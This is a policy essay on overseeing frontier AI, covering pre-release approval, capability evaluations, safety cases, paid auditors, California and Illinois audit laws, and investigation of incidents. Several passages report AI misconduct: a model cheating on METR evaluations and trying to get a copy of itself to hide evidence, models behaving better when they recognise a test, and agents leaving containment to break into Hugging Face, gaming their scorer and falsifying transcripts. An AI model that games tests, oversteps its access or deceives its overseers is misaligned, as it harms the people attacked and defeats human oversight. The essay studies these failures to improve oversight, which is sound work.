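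In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting AI models before release should be compulsory, as it is for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of only $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. OpenAI has proposed international technical standards for measuring capabilities and reporting incidents, but these would not automatically require licensing or review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

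### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A drug company sells the same molecule that it tested, for a stated use. AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, while their customers build products the developer never tested. An agency that approved AI models would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring one for every change might lead developers to delay security fixes, but if few changes required one, the model in use could soon differ greatly from the model the agency approved.

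In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires certain experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They doubt that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, some harms are too poorly understood to be assigned probabilities, risks can spread from one place to another, and several companies can be involved in a model's life. However, they think that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

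The lack of reliable probabilities also limits the worked example, which assumed a 5% chance that the model was unsafe. Drug trials estimate the chance of a harm by counting how many patients suffer it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of patients. By the same rule, showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without a failure. The test uses would also have to resemble real ones, including attempts by attackers to find requests that get past the model's safeguards, a difficulty that drug trials do not face.

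Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that the FDA assesses devices in narrow contexts, so its methods may miss unexpected capabilities or harms that arise because many services depend on one model. They also acknowledge that regulators often need the industry's expertise to judge a new product, so companies can influence them more easily.

The Cato Institute, which considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, complained after the Fable 5 order that the industry had no clear public standard for what makes a model "safe" or "dangerous". Without a standard, an agency could refuse a company it disliked and call the evidence insufficient. The FDA developed much of its standard after it gained its powers, by deciding individual applications and writing detailed rules. That history suggests that an AI agency could start without a complete standard, but it should publish the reasons for its decisions so that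 one can develop.

Release is also too late for the first review, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Drug law is a useful precedent, because companies need the FDA to give permission, or at least not object, before they start testing on people. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer trains a model further or gives it access to tools.

### What capability evaluations can measure

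Capability evaluations are the most common form of evidence about AI models. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores the results and compares them with a threshold or with human performance. Developers can repeat these tests cheaply on every version of a model, but the scores can be hard to interpret.

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks. It gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses such results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

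GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's (2026) evaluation. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks and widened the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

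A rule that required extra safeguards above 40 hours would therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the counting methods but not under METR's usual one. None of the methods is obviously right for every purpose. A model that breaks the rules has not shown that it can do the assigned work, but finding a hidden answer can require considerable skill, which a cyberattacker would value. An agency would have to choose the counting method before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose the method according to whether it wanted the rule to apply.

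METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR could not establish it from its own measurement.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators can see cheating if they know what to look for, but it is a harder problem when a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is in a test. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, investigated this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately performing badly in a test. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test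 environments, that differed substantially from the training.

For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The 0.4% figure may understate how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary use.

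In the worked example, a test had to catch about 65% of unsafe models to be worth relying on. If it caught 90% of the unsafe models that did not recognise they were being tested, and none of those that did, it would fall below 65% once about 28% of unsafe models recognised the test. Repeating the test would not help, because the same models would recognise it each time.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt problems. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that distinguishing a safer model from one that is better at hiding misbehaviour would require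 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic or examine a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's proposed training guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and evaluators would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

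### Controlled trials with people

Researchers can randomly assign beginners to do laboratory work with or without AI and compare the results. This tests whether a model that answers biology questions well can also help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

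The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. One group could then use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

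The main question was whether participants could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

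Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value given their statistical model and data, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The AI models therefore probably gave a modest benefit, and a very large one appears unlikely.

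The trial was too small to determine whether AI raised success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the 6.6% success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, for a total roughly four times the number they recruited.

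The participants also differed from the people a regulator would worry about. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and a determined attacker might use AI more skilfully. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. The result is an estimate of how much AI helped beginners with particular laboratory skills, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

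The study was published in February 2026, nearly eight months after its first session, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Most of the AI group's work used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. If the $2 billion benefit in the worked example arrived evenly over a year, an eight-month wait would reduce the value of the 90% accurate test from $1.22 billion to about $0.08 billion. Requiring a new trial for every model would therefore often be too slow. Regulators could instead commission trials regularly and use them to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can actually do.

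### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a model is safe enough to release, so someone has to explain how the pieces of evidence fit together. A safety case does this in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

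A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that a model is safe enough to offer to the public with certain safeguards. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a model with strong hacking skills, the smaller claims might be that its safeguards stop most attackers, that monitoring catches the rest before they do serious damage, and that nobody can steal the weights. Reviewers can then see which claims lack evidence and whether the main claim would follow if all the smaller ones were true.

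For example, at Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on forbidden cyber requests, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt succeeded or failed independently. A developer whose safety case relied on the refusal rate would have to explain why this was acceptable, perhaps because it would block the attacker after a few attempts or because a single answer would be of little use. It would also need evidence for that explanation.

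The weakness of a safety case is that the people preparing it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious hazards. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because the previous one caused no disaster.

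OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this kind of argument at an earlier decision point. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody has studied.

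Under OpenAI's proposed September guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The veto is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But the managers with the veto would still work for OpenAI, and the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

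By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. These attempts produce evidence for the claim that a model in a test cannot reach the outside world, which the company previously took too much for granted.

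On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

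OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, while one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. An advantage of perplexity is that a model cannot easily improve its score by breaking the rules of a task. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

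OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. For a shared threshold to work, someone outside the companies would have to run every model on the same text and keep that text secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on it and change its score without changing what the model can do.

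## Auditors and who pays them

A government office without the staff to examine frontier models can rely on outside auditors, who already check companies' accounts and factories' emissions. The company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

### What happens in an audit

Auditors can check a company's controls or test its models. Checking controls means finding out whether the company does what it has promised or what the law requires. If a developer's safety framework calls for certain tests before release, the auditor looks for records showing that staff ran them and that the results reached the people who decided on the release. Testing a model means giving it tasks, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or trying to get past its safeguards.

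Audits of a company's controls, such as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, might miss a dangerous model if the company's framework is weak. But testing the model would not reveal that hundreds of employees could copy its weights.

The company usually appoints the auditor, as each signatory of the White House Accord will do. The contract sets the fee, what the auditor will examine and whether the company can end the work early. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, or require its approval before the company dismisses one.

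Auditors also need access inside the company. Someone who tests a model only through the public interface cannot see how it behaves without its filters or what it does internally, and checking controls requires internal records and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can explain in ten minutes why the team dropped a test, and that reason may not be in the documents.

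Access can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running its models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator who depends on free credits may be unable to continue if the company stops providing them, although METR's use of them doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

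The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. Without an outside standard, an auditor can do little more than check whether the company follows its own framework.

If only management receives the auditor's report, management can ignore it. A board committee could order changes. A regulator could investigate further or impose a penalty, provided the law lets it see the report and act on it.

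### How payment affects what auditors report

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It finds a serious problem, and reporting it would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $2 million. If the auditor hides the problem, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost business. That is an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the auditor is on average $1.5 million better off hiding the problem.

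Many auditors would report the problem anyway, but a system that depends on their willingness to lose money will tend to favour less scrupulous ones. In this example, a regulator could make honest reporting cheaper than concealment by raising the chance of exposure above 20%. It could also stop the developer from choosing its auditor, so that a critical report would no longer put the contract at risk. Even a small chance of exposure would then give the auditor a reason to be honest.

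Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested both remedies in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

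About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which is called back-checking. In the second year, the researchers also paid the assigned auditors more for accurate readings.

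Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings often clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors had made them up.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the old incentives, rather than a lack of skill or equipment, caused much of the false reporting.

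Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show precisely how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have had a much smaller effect, because an auditor could still have saved money by making up readings instead of visiting the plant.

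### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in AI auditing, and may be worse because there are so few clients. An auditor who offends a leading AI developer may lose a large part of the market, while one who loses a factory as a client can find another among several hundred. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

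Central payment would be easy to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors from the proceeds, so the industry would still bear the cost. If six developers each had one $5 million audit a year, the regulator would need to collect only $30 million annually.

Random assignment would be harder because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and few organisations have the necessary skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. A regulator could still choose at random among the few qualified auditors and keep each one in place for two or three years.

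Even if auditors were assigned, a developer could still reward a lenient one, for example by offering its staff well-paid jobs or buying other services from the firm. AI companies, which compete with auditors for the same experts, have more to offer than factories in Gujarat did.

Back-checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit. A second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the same model, which is easier in one respect than repeating a pollution reading, since a factory's emissions change from day to day. The team can also check factual claims about controls, such as whether a particular manager approved a release beforehand. But it cannot check in the same way whether a framework is strict enough. Pollution limits are numbers, while two competent and honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

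Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. More honest audits reduced pollution at least partly because the plants expected the regulator to act on bad readings. The same reform would probably achieve less where no authority can act on an auditor's findings about an AI model.

### The laws in California and Illinois

California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary credential for some of them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer to hire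 an auditor.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of a model's hacking ability, with no examination of the company's controls, would therefore probably fall outside it. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits it covers. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several rules for them:

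- An auditor may not examine a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- It may not assess its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. They also may not work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had significant responsibility for its subject as employees of the company.
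- The auditor must keep its reports and the supporting evidence for at least 10 years.

An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them begin negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit is finished. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

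The auditor has to describe the audit's limits in its report, including any important evidence it could not see. Without this requirement, a developer could restrict access and then advertise a clean result. But the report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the state. The ten-year rule will help investigators and courts only if they know the audit took place and have the power to obtain the records.

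The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Because the state will not routinely see the reports, it will depend heavily on complaints from people who have seen them, such as the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

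Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor shows expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consider the applicant's staff, proposed tests and conflicts of interest. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but does not stop the company from hiring a different verifier the next year.

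Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The report need not include findings about particular companies. The agency can suspend or end a verifier's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

A developer's main legal reason to hire a verifier is that an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI system. The developer could use a good audit to argue that it had been careful. But a bad audit could help an injured person prove negligence, so a company that expects one may prefer not to hire a verifier.

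On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The statutory ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

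Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement after opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers that need an auditor for Illinois might look first to those with a California credential, so the Illinois requirement could give California's voluntary scheme its first customers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override the Illinois requirement and substitute federal audits.

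The September order also asked officials and outside experts whether California should go further. Their November report proposes that the state set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. CalMatters adds that the report recommends considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to auditors, the arrangement Gujarat tested.

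| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Which standard applies? | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The verifier's methods, which the state considers when designating it | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer | Not specified | State regulators, without redactions |
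| What does a bad finding trigger? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider it | A possible shutdown order if catastrophe is imminent |

These proposals need legislation. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted it and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, so they would have about two weeks to set up licensing for a profession that barely exists.

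### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was a member of Newsom's expert group. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed a much larger role for private overseers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments cannot write detailed technical rules for AI quickly enough, and that an industry left to regulate itself is not accountable to anyone with democratic authority.

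In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private companies then develop ways of achieving it and apply for licences as regulators. AI developers must buy regulation from one of these companies, but can choose which. The private regulators compete to provide oversight that is cheaper, faster or less disruptive. The government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

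Competition could draw money and talent into better methods of oversight. A private regulator that invented a reliable automatic test could sell it to every developer, whereas a government agency might struggle to hire the people who could build one. Legislatures would also not need to amend statutes whenever the technology changed.

One objection is that a developer would choose the most lenient regulator, as happened with credit-rating agencies. These agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They originally sold ratings to investors, but since the 1970s the companies that issue debt have paid for most ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could seek preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most favourable one.

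*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), written by a commission that Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Shopping for ratings was only part of the cause. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated the effects of a nationwide fall in house prices, but an agency that made its models stricter risked losing business to a competitor.

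In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to some securities. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up such a system. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. Reformers may find it similarly hard to change how developers pay AI auditors once developers and auditors have built their businesses around the arrangement.

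Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent a race to leniency by withdrawing the licences of regulators that miss their targets. This could work for frequent harms. If the clients of one private regulator caused three times as many privacy breaches as similar companies, officials would notice within a year or two. For rare catastrophes, however, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for a decade. Officials would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the government hoped to buy from the market.

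SB 813 originally resembled a regulatory market. Under a 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models but could not have changed those bodies' plans for reducing risk, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Bodies applying for designation would have assessed their own independence from industry. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

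That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed it, and the final law offers developers little reward for passing. They therefore have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire one at all. The November proposals avoid this trade-off by making verification compulsory, and having the state assign verifiers would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones. But verifiers who did not compete for clients would have less reason to improve their methods, unless the state gave more work to those whose findings held up in back-checks.

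### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit may also come too late, because developers change their models so often. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, partly to verify any agreed slowdown in development. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have similar access to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

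Embedded evaluators could notice that a team had skipped a test, or had begun using a model internally before anyone reviewed it, while there was still time to object. They would also know whom to ask, which would address Chiodo's point about access to people.

But working in the same office as the company's staff could make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo worried that evaluators would make friends with the staff. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

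The critics also dislike Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei wrote that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But the most damaging findings may well involve security flaws or unreleased products, so a company could often give a legitimate reason for removing them. Some redaction is necessary, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Sending the full report to a regulator, as California's experts recommend for licensed verifiers, would let the regulator check whether each redaction was justified.

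Employee-like access might change how a model behaves. In August the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but evaluators who used only staff accounts could form a slightly too favourable view of a model. They could reduce this bias by repeating some tests while posing as ordinary customers.

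Both companies' commitments are voluntary, and by early December there was little public evidence of evaluators working inside either company on these terms. In his September order, Newsom asked whether California should require on-site verifiers, but the November recommendations have not yet become law. Until a law settles the matter, Anthropic and OpenAI can decide which evaluators to admit, how long they stay and whether to invite them back. Embedded evaluators will therefore face much the same pressure as auditors who depend on their clients for work.

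## Monitoring, incident reports and investigations after release

Audits and tests will miss some failures, so governments can also require developers to watch for them and report them. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, both of which began in the company's internal work, show how much can go wrong in this process.

### From an incident to a changed rule

Learning from an incident takes six steps. Someone has to detect it, and the staff who notice it have to alert people who can respond. The company then reports it to a public authority, an independent investigator works out what happened, and someone publishes the findings. Finally, a regulator requires the company, and any others with the same weakness, to fix that weakness.

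Any of these steps can fail. Monitoring may not cover the system, or an engineer may treat an alert as routine. The company may delay its report while it gathers facts, or decide that the law does not require one. Investigators may see only what the company chooses to show them. Their findings may stay secret, or nobody may have the power to order a correction.

If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 26% of incidents would lead to a correction. Making one step work perfectly would raise this to 33%, so a new reporting law achieves little by itself if detection and investigation remain weak.

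### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, in an environment it intended to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

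OpenAI had warnings for almost two months. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

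On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and added restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

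Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools that sort through security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Other victims may not have the staff or computers to do this.

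OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. After the two companies compared what they knew, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it announced this on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious, because responders investigated two alerts before the break-in and the tests continued or soon resumed both times. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this would have helped only if the person who received the alert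 had stopped the run.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. These changes make pausing the default, which would probably have helped more in June than another alert.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI examined the whole sequence of events and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also found that agents had used other outside services without permission and had later compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It invited METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from misaligned AI, to give a separate view of the agents' behaviour.

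METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or retrieve data directly from the company's systems.

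Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

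Some agents also tampered with the evidence, falsifying entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no successful large-scale falsification but could not exclude it. The three of them had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made mistakes, and because it had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

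OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out how short the period was. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned corrections. They also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the investigators did not examine why staff had let the June run continue.

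OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted. They accepted no fee, but investigators who need an invitation have much the same problem as auditors who need a client's next contract. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

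In this case OpenAI was unusually cooperative. It first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much more complete set, which led them to revise their report substantially. Another company could have stopped after the first visit, and the public would have received a less accurate account.

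### The Medicare portal

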